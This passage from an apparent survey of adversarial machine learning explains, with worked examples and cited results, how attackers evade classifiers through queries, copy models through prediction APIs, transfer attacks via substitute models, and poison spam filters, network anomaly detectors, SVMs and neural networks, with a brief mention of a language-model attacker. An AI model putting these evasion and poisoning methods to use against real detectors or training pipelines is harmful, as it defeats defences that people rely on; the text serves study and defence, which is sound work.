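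With some classifiers, an attacker can't efficiently find the best evading message through queries alone. Suppose a filter passes exactly two messages and the attacker knows only the less useful one. The filter rejects every other message, so its answers don't help locate the better one, and the attacker must get lucky or try exponentially many messages.

Linear classifiers with continuous features are much easier:

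1. Start from the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the passing input, until the verdict changes. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Use bisection on that feature to find a point very close to the boundary, then move a fixed distance back into the passing side.
3. From there, change each other feature until the verdict flips. The further it has to move, the smaller its weight.
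4. Return to x⁰ and change only the feature with the largest weight for its price, until the input passes.

Suppose the filter blocks a message when 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 10 exceeds 0. Starting from (0, 0), the verdict flips when x₁ alone rises past 5 or x₂ alone rises past 2, so the attacker learns that x₂ has 2.5 times the weight of x₁ without seeing the score. Now suppose a blocked message starts at x⁰ = (5, 2), and a unit change in either feature counts equally. The attacker can get it through by lowering x₁ by 5 or x₂ by 2. Lowering both would take a total change between 2 and 5, so the smallest change involves only one feature, x₂.

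Bisection lets the attacker locate the boundary with few queries. Each query tests the midpoint between a value that passes and one that doesn't, which halves the interval containing the boundary. Ten queries shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024, and twenty by about a million.

Bisection is impossible when each feature only records whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word can ever affect the classifier's output is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight can change the output only if other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

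They still found a method that never costs more than twice the minimum, provided that every changed word costs the same. It starts with the passing message and undoes any change the message can do without. It then tries to replace two changes with a single new one, and repeats both steps until neither works. To see why this is enough, suppose the message still has five changes when two would do, and that the score has to fall by 4. Undoing any one of the five would get the message blocked, so the other four lower the score by less than 4 in total. Split those four into two pairs, and one pair must contribute less than 2. But the better change in the two-change solution contributes at least 2, so it could have replaced that pair. (The full proof also covers changes that appear in both solutions.)

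Lowd and Meek ran an optimised version 1,000 times on each of their Hotmail filters. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median run changed 23 words to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past the maximum entropy filter. The median number of changed words was at most 17 per cent above the minimum, and the worst was 50 per cent above. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Using only the 1,000 most frequent words reduced the queries to 25,000 and 10,000, but meant changing a few more words. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of maximum entropy runs in which swapping words between the two starting messages never changed the filter's classification.

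### Beyond straight boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the guarantee to classifiers whose blocked inputs or passing inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of a centre.

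Suppose first that the blocked region is convex. With two features weighted equally in the cost, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around x⁰, and each of its four corners changes a single feature. If the filter blocks all four corners, convexity means it blocks the whole diamond, so no evasion costs C or less. If a corner passes, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. The attacker can therefore estimate the minimum cost by bisecting on C. If the minimum lies between 1 and 1,000, ten rounds of bisection on a logarithmic scale narrow it down to within 1 per cent. With n features there are 2n corners to test in each round, so ten rounds with 100 features take at most 2,000 queries.

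Nelson and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by searching several steps along one direction before checking the others. For L rounds of bisection, their method takes on the order of L + √L·n queries, compared with L·n for Lowd and Meek's method on linear classifiers. They also proved that no method can always succeed with fewer than n queries.

In an anomaly detector, the passing region is usually the convex one. An edge of the diamond can then touch that region even when all the diamond's corners are blocked. Nelson and colleagues sampled points with a random walk inside the passing region and repeatedly cut away parts that lay outside the diamond. The number of queries is polynomial, but it grows roughly as n⁵, which is ten billion for 100 features before counting constant factors.

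The choice of cost matters even more. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker wants a small Euclidean distance, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially. To guarantee a distance within a factor s of the minimum, an attacker needs at least

(s²/(s² − 1))^((n − 2)/2)

queries. For a digit of 784 pixels and a factor of two, that is more than 10⁴⁸. A ball bulges out between any small set of points on its surface, so checking a few directions says little about the rest. The 2n corners guarantee only a factor of √n, or 28 for the digit.

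### Label-only attacks on deep networks

Label-only attacks on images remain possible despite a result like 10⁴⁸, which applies only to an attacker who wants a guarantee that holds even for the worst-case convex region. Attackers of deep networks accept a small change with no guarantee that it is near the smallest.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the boundary attack, the first label-only attack to work on large photographs. Like Lowd and Meek's word method, it starts from an input that already gets the wrong label and moves towards the original. The starting image can be random noise or a photograph of the class the attacker wants. At each step, the attack makes a small random move sideways, staying at the same distance from the original, and then moves slightly closer. It keeps the new image if the network still gives a wrong label, and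 otherwise returns to the previous one. The attack also adjusts its step size based on how many sideways moves keep the wrong label. Near a flat boundary, about half should, so a much lower share means the steps are too large.

On ResNet-50, a photograph classifier, the boundary attack took about 1.2 million queries to converge. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, but its median squared change to the image was more than twice as large. The boundary attack needed far fewer queries to reach a change too small to notice. Because it doesn't use gradients, it also got past defensive distillation, which only hides them. Brendel and colleagues tried the attack on two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities. These were harder to fool than the research networks, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

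The boundary attack learns little from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer to estimate the gradient. Their attack first bisects between the original and a misclassified image to find a point x near the boundary. It then makes B small random moves from x and computes

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is the size of the move, and φ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Moves that keep the wrong label count forwards and the others backwards, so the average points away from the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, halving it until the label is wrong, and bisects back towards the original.

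Suppose that in two dimensions the label is wrong wherever x₁ > 0, and that the attacker tries the directions (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The four labels give the signs +, −, + and −, so the average of the signed directions is (0.7, −0.1), which is only 8 degrees from the true direction (1, 0).

Estimating the gradient is much harder in high dimension, because almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary. If the number of queries B is much smaller than the number of dimensions d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(2B/πd), where 1 would be a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. With 100 queries, the cosine is roughly 0.3 for a digit and 0.02 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. High dimension has little effect on bisection, which takes 15 queries for the digit and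 26 for the photograph at the precision Chen and colleagues use.

The older methods measure every feature separately, which would take over a million queries for such a photograph at ten queries per feature. HopSkipJump estimates only a rough direction, moves, and estimates again. The table gives the median Euclidean distance from the original after a given number of queries. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and any wrong label counts as success.

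| Images and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, boundary attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| Digits, HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Large photographs, boundary attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Large photographs, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

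For a large photograph, a distance of 0.84 is about half a level per colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder. In such attacks on large photographs, HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, possibly because starting from an image of the target class can lead the search to a poor local solution.

At the time, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so an attacker could have sent 20,000 queries in 11 minutes. Sending 1.2 million would have taken 11 hours and given the service more time to detect a stream of near-identical images. Later attacks need even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares candidate directions using an approximate distance to the boundary, and outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six photograph classifiers.

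An attacker targeting a language model changes text instead of pixels, but can get equally limited feedback. Canale's attacker also saw only verdicts, yet it often succeeded within eight tries, far fewer than any of the image attacks needed. But this attacker was a language model and could start with plausible stories instead of random noise.

### Copying a model through its answers

Many prediction services return a probability along with the label, which reveals far more about the model than the label alone. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) exploited this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Logistic regression turns its score into a probability p, and an attacker can recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and starting score, and n + 1 suitable queries determine all n weights and the starting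 score.

The toy spam filter has a starting score of −1.0 and weights of +3.0 for "viagra" and +1.2 for "free". If it reported probabilities, an empty message would get 0.269, which corresponds to a score of −1.0. A message containing only "free" would get 0.550, which corresponds to a score of 0.2, so the weight of "free" must be 1.2. A third query would reveal the weight of "viagra" without bisection.

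For decision trees, Tramèr and colleagues used the returned confidence value to recognise which leaf an input had reached, then varied one feature at a time to find the tests leading to that leaf. They demonstrated extraction on services run by Amazon and BigML. Withholding the probabilities means copying requires more queries but does not prevent it, since Lowd and Meek's line searches recover a linear model from labels alone. Once the attacker has a good copy, they can run any white-box attack on it without further queries to the original model.

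### Attacking a substitute

The attacker's copy of the model, called a surrogate, does not have to be accurate. In the 2013 PDF experiment, the surrogate was nearly as useful to the attacker as the target, but it used the same learning algorithm. Biggio and Roli treat an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm as a separate case. A surrogate also helps when the attacker knows the algorithm but cannot easily optimise against it, as with a decision forest.

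In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files with a random forest, without access to its model. They trained an SVM as a substitute and ran the 2013 gradient attack on it. They then wrote the resulting changes into a part of each file that PDF readers skip and submitted the files to PDFrate, where their scores fell substantially. A simpler attack that imitated the features of harmless files, without using a gradient, also lowered the scores, so knowing which features the service used was already a large advantage.

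Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer between types of model more systematically in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They built adversarial digits on logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a deep network, and tried each set on all five. Transfer was far from symmetric. Digits altered to fool logistic regression usually fooled the SVM and the tree too, while those altered to fool the tree almost never fooled the network. One possible reason is that an attack on a tree only has to cross a few thresholds, which other models don't use.

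An attacker without suitable training data can create it by having the target model label inputs. Papernot and colleagues had the target label a small set of inputs, then trained a substitute model on them. They moved the inputs in directions that changed the substitute's answer, had the target label the results, and repeated the process. Brendel and colleagues objected that this had worked on data such as digits, where members of a class look much alike, but that nobody had shown it to work on more varied photographs. An attacker can instead build each adversarial example against several substitutes at once. Brendel and colleagues report that this can raise the success rate on the target to 100 per cent in some settings.

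Results on more recent models are mixed. Tang and Li's good words transferred from an SVM to language models, and Djilani and colleagues' adversarial examples transferred from a neural network to a random forest. But malware altered to evade EMBER's decision trees seldom evaded other detectors. A substitute model is more likely to help if it uses the same features as the target, and commercial antivirus products may use quite different ones.

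### Why attacks transfer

Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained transfer in terms of gradients. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ that of the substitute's. The attacker moves a distance ε in the direction of ĝ, and for small ε the target's loss rises by about

ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, limits the damage that even a white-box attacker can do. The cosine is the share of that damage that survives the transfer. If ε is 0.5, ‖g‖ is 5 and the cosine is 0.4, the loss rises by 1.0 instead of the white-box attacker's 2.5. A target with a gradient of size 1 would lose only 0.2 to the same transfer attack.

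The complexity of the models affects both factors. A target trained with only a weak penalty on complexity tends to have larger gradients, so it is easier to fool with or without access to it, as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter was. A more complex substitute has a more irregular loss surface, and its gradient depends more on chance features of its own training data, so that gradient is less likely to point in the same direction as the target's. A simpler substitute can therefore work better than one that imitates the target's design more closely.

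The cosine need not be large. Two random directions in a space of 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.4 between two digit classifiers would be far larger than expected by chance. Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples may explain this agreement. If models trained on similar data learn the same predictive but fragile features, changing those features should fool all of them.

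The formula also relates substitutes to queries, since both provide an estimate of the target's gradient. For a large photograph, HopSkipJump would need nearly 10,000 queries at a single point to reach a cosine of 0.2, while a substitute with that much alignment provides the same estimate quality without any queries there. Attackers can also combine the two methods. Chen and colleagues describe a version of the boundary attack that draws its random moves partly from a substitute's gradient and needs far fewer queries, as long as the substitute resembles the target closely enough.

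## How were spam filters and anomaly detectors poisoned?

The owner of a spam filter has to retrain it regularly because both spam and ordinary mail change over time, and some of the new training messages come from spammers. An anomaly detector that keeps learning from network traffic has the same problem. Attackers can therefore influence either system just by sending it data. The damage they can do depends partly on their share of the training data.

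### A limit for every learning algorithm

The limit mentioned earlier comes from *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993). A learner can achieve an error of ε only if the corrupted share of the data stays below ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10 per cent, the limit is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The proof constructs two situations that require different classifiers but produce the same training data. Suppose that 90 per cent of spam is advertisements and 90 per cent of legitimate mail is personal letters. In one situation, the remaining spam is newsletters and the remaining legitimate mail is receipts. In the other, the remaining spam is receipts and the remaining legitimate mail is newsletters. The attacker corrupts one in eleven examples of each class. If newsletters are really spam, the attacker plants receipts among the spam examples, so every eleven contain on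 average nine advertisements, one genuine newsletter and one planted receipt. If receipts are really spam, the attacker plants newsletters instead, which produces the same mixture. The attacker corrupts the legitimate examples in the same way. The learner can only guess which situation it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10 per cent of each class.

In general, the planted share β has to match the genuine share of the ambiguous kind, which is (1 − β)ε. Solving β = (1 − β)ε gives the limit, ε/(1 + ε). Collecting more data does not help, because the new examples arrive in the same proportions. Even below the limit, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as ε/Δ², according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, where Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the limit. Narrowing the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.1 multiplies this term by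 a hundred.

This is a worst-case result. The learner has to cope with any distribution of messages, including one in which exactly 10 per cent of each class is ambiguous. If newsletters and receipts made up 30 per cent of their classes, this particular attack would need 23 per cent of the data. Kearns and Li's attacker also knows the correct answers and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. They chose this attacker because they saw no reason to expect real errors, such as those from faulty hardware, to follow a convenient pattern. If the only errors are random label flips, algorithms can learn some kinds of rule at any error rate below one half.

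Kearns and Li also showed that, for a finite set of possible rules, a learner with enough data and unlimited time can tolerate any corrupted share below ε/4, where ε is the allowed error. If the allowed error is 10 per cent, the learner can tolerate any share below 2.5 per cent, so the 9 per cent limit overstates the tolerable share by a factor of four at most. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the corrupted share as essentially the lowest error any algorithm can guarantee.

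### The dictionary attack

By this reasoning, an attacker with 1 per cent of the data need not cause an error much above 1 per cent. An actual filter can do far worse. SpamBayes, which Wittel and Wu had evaded with common words, gives each word w a raw score

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain w. If the two classes are equally large, P(w) is simply the share of messages containing w that are spam. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value x:

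f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)),

where N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets how strong the pull is. A statistical test combines up to 150 of the scores furthest from 0.5 into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message with a score of up to 0.15 is legitimate, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything between is "unsure".

Suppose a word occurs in 1 of 5,000 spam messages and 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its raw score is 1/21, or 0.05, so it is strong evidence of legitimate mail. Now the owner trains the filter on 101 more spam messages, all of which contain the word. The score becomes

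(5,000 × 102) / (5,000 × 102 + 5,101 × 20) = 0.83,

and the word is evidence of spam. A common word is much harder to shift. If it occurs in 50 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, its score also starts at 0.05 but rises only to 0.13. The attack therefore works mainly on rarer words, and a dictionary has plenty of those.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes. Their attacker controls the body of each message but not the headers, and the filter's owner always labels the attack messages as spam. These labels are correct, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the owner stops using it and reads the spam too.

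Adding words never weakens this attack, because each word's score depends almost entirely on its own counts, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word. To approximate this, Nelson and colleagues used two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet discussions. The lists share about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list adds slang and common misspellings.

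Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. The Usenet version of the attack used 101 messages, or 1 per cent of the training data, and made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. That figure may include messages marked "unsure", which they consider nearly as harmful as blocked ones because the user has to sort through them. The dictionary version did less damage. A simulated attack that included every word in the victim's mail soon made the filter classify all legitimate messages as spam.

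The figure of 1 per cent understates how much data the attacker sent, because each message contained tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2 per cent of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar units) as all the clean mail together. At 1 per cent, it would have contained about three times as many. Messages this long are easy to spot, although SpamBayes considers only which words occur in a message, not the message's length.

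### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows more about the victim's mail can send much shorter messages. In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competing company, its products and its staff. Once the owner has trained the filter on this spam, the filter may block the bid.

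Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets, with 5,000 clean training messages and 300 attack messages. (They describe the 300 as 16 per cent of the original mail, but it is 6 per cent.) When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of a target's words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time. The success rate fell with fewer attack messages. An attacker who guessed half the words and sent 100 messages got 32 per cent of the targets misclassified.

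Wrong guesses do the attacker little harm. Suppose two words each occur in 1 of 2,500 spam messages and 10 of 2,500 legitimate ones. The attacker guesses only the first word, so all 300 attack messages contain it and none contain the second. The first word's spam score rises from 0.09 to 0.96. The second word's score falls only from 0.09 to 0.08, because the word now occurs in a smaller share of spam.

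The focused attack is also harder to notice, because most other mail still arrives. Nelson and colleagues proposed a test that rejects training messages if they make the filter less accurate. It caught every dictionary attack message but could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam.

### Moving the mean

A spam filter learns from examples of both classes, but many anomaly detectors learn only from normal data. Kearns and Li showed that this can make poisoning much easier. For rules that require some yes-or-no features to be present and others absent, a learner that sees only one class can tolerate a corrupted share of less than ε/(n − 1), where ε is the allowed error and n is the number of features. With 100 features and an allowed error of 10 per cent, that is about 0.1 per cent of the training examples. This is again a worst case, and a simple detector that flags points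 far from the average can be analysed more exactly.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described an anomaly detector that accepts any point within a distance r of the mean of its training data and flags everything else. To keep up with changes, it adds the points it accepts to the training data and recalculates the mean. The attacker wants to move the accepted region until it includes a malicious point that is currently outside it.

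The best strategy is to place each new point on the line from the mean to the malicious point, right at the edge of the accepted region. The detector accepts it, and the mean moves slightly in that direction. The edge moves too, so the next point can go a little further. With n clean points at the start, the mean moves by r/(n + 1), then r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the total shift in radii is

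D = 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Shifting the mean by D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points, where n is the number of clean points. With 100 clean points, that is about 170 attack points for one radius and 1,900 for three. The number rises exponentially because the attacker's earlier points also count towards the mean and make it harder to move.

The attacker also has to wait for the detector to retrain. If 900 points arrive before the detector recalculates the mean, they must all lie within the original radius, so they move the mean of 100 clean points by only 0.9 radii. The same 900 points would move it by 2.3 radii if the detector retrained after each one. If the detector retrains once a week, the mean can therefore move by at most one radius a week, however much data the attacker sends.

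Nelson and Joseph published the exponential result in 2006, for a detector that never discards data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, called the result surprisingly optimistic and pointed out that such a detector stops adapting to legitimate changes, because genuine new points, like malicious ones, have less effect as the training data accumulate. To stay useful, the detector has to discard old data.

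Suppose the detector always bases its mean on n points. In the simplest version, each new point replaces one that sits exactly at the current mean, so every attack point moves the mean by r/n, however many came before. The shift after i points is i/n, and the cost is now proportional to the distance:

| Shift of the mean | Attack points, all data kept (100 clean points at the start) | Attack points, always 100 points kept |
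|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 170 | 100 |
| 2 radii | about 640 | 200 |
| 3 radii | about 1,900 | 300 |
| 5 radii | about 14,700 | 500 |

Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. The attacker can respond by calculating, for each stored point, how far in the desired direction a new point can go and still replace it. In simulations, the number of points the attacker needed was again proportional to the distance, and with many features this rule was even less secure than the simplest version. Keeping more points slows the attack but also slows the detector's adaptation to real changes.

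### When most of the traffic is genuine

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. In practice genuine traffic keeps arriving too, and it pulls the mean back. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points. An attack point pushes the mean forward by r/n, while a genuine point pulls it back by D·r/n on average, where D is the current shift in radii. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

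D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can expect to move the mean by at most 0.053 radii, even with unlimited time. This limit is a much greater obstacle to a determined attacker than the exponential effort required. The share of traffic ν needed to move the mean by D radii is D/(1 + D). This has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit because in both cases the attacker's data have to balance a fraction of the genuine data.

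The calculation assumes that the detector always accepts genuine points. If the accepted region moves far enough to exclude some of them, those points no longer pull it back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring false alarms and turning off retraining when the false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can shift the mean by only about 0.058 radii.

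They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack generated with Metasploit, a security testing tool. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. The poison had to be working requests, so the attacker joined pieces of ordinary requests and put them in a part of the message that web servers are supposed to ignore. An attacker who controlled all new traffic succeeded after replacing at most 35 per cent of 250 training requests.

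The malicious requests were close to normal ones, typically 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At these distances, keeping all the old data makes little difference. For a shift of 0.179 radii with 1,000 training points, the attacker must add about 196 points if the detector keeps all the old data and 179 if it doesn't. The exponential growth in the number of points needed matters only for attacks that look very different from normal traffic.

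A limit on the attacker's share of the traffic was a greater obstacle. According to the formula, the attacker needed between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of all traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of an attack predicted to need 15.2 per cent, the attacker succeeded with 16 per cent and failed with 14 per cent. Supplying this much traffic would be difficult at a busy website, but probably easy at one with few visitors.

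### Hiding a flood of network traffic

Real detectors often model both the average of their measurements and how those measurements vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the data vary most. A PCA-based traffic detector treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them. It can detect a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, because the flood raises the load on an unusual combination of network links.

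*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed how to hide such a flood. The attacker controls one site in the network and sends junk traffic along the flood's future route while the detector is collecting training data. The amount of junk varies a lot, so the directions that PCA classes as normal shift towards that route. When the flood arrives, more of it looks like normal variation.

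Suppose a detector watches two links and keeps only one normal direction. Traffic on link A has a variance of 100, traffic on link B has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently, so the normal direction lies along A. A flood that adds equally to both links lies at 45 degrees to that direction, which leaves 71 per cent of the flood's size outside it. The attacker adds junk traffic that rises and falls by the same amount on both links together, with a variance of 49.5 on each. This turns the normal direction 22.5 degrees towards the flood, leaving only 38 per cent outside. At the same alarm threshold, the flood could be nearly twice as large without triggering the alarm.

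Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used four normal directions and trained on one week of measurements, taken every five minutes on 54 links. They compared two ways of adding junk traffic. The first switched at random between no junk and a fixed amount. The second added more junk when the traffic leaving the attacker's site was already above average, and it did better because it used information about the real traffic.

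Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding junk that increased traffic on the links along the route by an average of 4 per cent doubled this rate, and a 10 per cent increase raised it to 24 per cent. All of the junk arrived within a single training week.

The attacker can also increase the junk gradually, which Rubinstein and colleagues call a "boiling frog" strategy. Its advantage is that no single week shows a large change. Each week the detector retrains on traffic that already includes some junk, so a slightly larger amount the following week looks less unusual. When traffic grew by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection. That growth adds up to about 16 per cent, so this result doesn't show that a gradual attack needs less junk in total than a sudden one.

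Using more normal directions did not protect the detector. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then developed a defence for this type of detector in *Antidote*. Later work also poisoned neural network detectors. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* proposes two algorithms for generating poison against neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and keep training on new measurements.

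## How did choosing poison become an optimisation problem, and does it work on neural networks?

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed no calculation, because adding words never weakened the attack. With most learners, the most harmful training point is not obvious. The general method is to treat the features of the planted points as variables and search for the values that make the trained model perform worst.

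### A problem inside a problem

The attacker has a clean training set D and a separate clean validation set V, and chooses a poison set P to

maximise L(V, w*), where w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w).

Here w is the model's parameters and L(S, w) is its loss on a set S. The inner problem is the owner's ordinary training. The poison is not in V, so it can raise the loss on V only by changing w*. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best response.

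Suppose a learner has one weight w, fits the score wx to labels of +1 and −1 by least squares, and classifies by the sign of the score. The clean data are five points at x = 1 with label +1 and five at x = −1 with label −1, so w = 1. The attacker adds one point at x_c with label −1, and the best weight becomes

w = (10 − x_c)/(10 + x_c²).

With x_c at 1, the weight is 0.82 and the model still gets every clean point right. With x_c at 4, the weight is 0.23, and once x_c passes 10 the weight is negative and the model gets every clean point wrong.

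Most learners have no such formula for w, but the attacker can still work out which way to move x_c. At the best weight, the slope of the training loss is zero:

10w − 10 + (w·x_c + 1)x_c = 0.

If x_c changes slightly, w has to change so that this stays true. Differentiating gives

dw/dx_c = −(2w·x_c + 1)/(10 + x_c²),

which is about −0.24 at x_c = 1. Moving the planted point out by 0.1 should therefore lower the weight by about 0.024, and the attacker knows this without retraining the model.

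### The attack on support vector machines

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) applied the same reasoning to SVMs. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data (a worst case that they admit is generally unrealistic), and can draw more data from the same source for validation.

Let m = y·g(x), where y is a point's label (+1 or −1) and g(x) is the SVM's score for it. After training, the points fall into three groups. Points with m above 1 are on the correct side of the boundary, outside the margin, and have no weight in the score. Points with m below 1 are inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and have the maximum weight, C. Points with m exactly 1 are on the edge of the margin, with weights in between. If the planted point moves slightly and no point changes group, the weights of the edge points and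 the constant term must adjust to keep those points on the edge. This gives a set of linear equations whose solution predicts how the SVM's score will change at every validation point.

The attack then goes as follows:

1. Copy a training point from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Use the equations to find the direction in which moving the point raises the validation loss fastest. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m).
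4. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Update the SVM, and repeat from step 3 until the validation loss stops rising noticeably.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the groups stay the same. The search also stops if the planted point ends up safely outside the margin, because the gradient is proportional to the point's weight in the SVM, which is then zero. With a linear kernel, the loss has no upper limit, as in the one-weight example, so Biggio and colleagues had to keep the planted point within a fixed range.

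They tested the attack on linear SVMs that each learned to tell two digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0) from 100 examples. Adding one mislabelled digit gave SVMs that misclassified 2 to 5 per cent of test digits. After the attack adjusted that digit's pixels, the error was 15 to 20 per cent. The adjustments made the digit look more like its false label. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1. These figures come from single runs. In repeated runs, the average error rose steadily as they planted more points, but the results varied a lot.

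One bad example in about a hundred raised the error by more than ten percentage points, but 100 digits is a very small training set for a model with 784 weights. When Lu and colleagues later repeated the attack on 1s and 7s with the planted share fixed at 3 per cent, it became less effective as the training set grew.

### From SVMs to other learners

In machine teaching, a teacher who knows how a learner works designs a training set that will produce a chosen model. Mei and Zhu treated the poisoner as a hostile teacher in 2015. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) credits them with a single framework for convex learners, for which every local minimum of the training loss is a global minimum. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) explains how such an attack works on SVMs, logistic regression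 and linear regression. The attacker replaces the learner's training problem with its optimality conditions, which leaves an ordinary constrained problem, and looks for the smallest change to the training set that achieves the attacker's goal. That goal can be any condition on the trained model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives the example of making the model put one chosen item in a chosen class, which is targeted poisoning.

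For a model with many parameters, the derivative from the one-weight example becomes

dw/dx_c = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇_w ℓ)/∂x_c,

where ℓ is the loss on the planted point and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. (In the example, H is just 10 + x_c².) With p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a network of 450,000 parameters, which is small, that means about 200 billion entries.

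*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reduced the computation by using influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a model would change if one training point counted slightly more. The method only requires products of H with certain vectors, so H never has to be computed in full. Each training example's contribution to such a product takes about as much computation as a gradient. For logistic regression on digits, the estimated effects of removing a point closely matched the results of retraining without it.

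The formula assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Neither assumption holds for a deep network, so Koh and Liang substituted a convex approximation around the trained parameters. Their poisoning attack mostly avoided the problem because, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues, it kept the network's learned features fixed and poisoned only a logistic classifier that used them.

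Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted to poison all the layers of a neural network. Their method, back-gradient optimisation, replaces the fully trained model with one trained for a limited number of gradient steps, then applies the chain rule back through those steps to the planted point. Storing the parameters at every step would take too much memory, so the attack recovers them by running the training steps in reverse.

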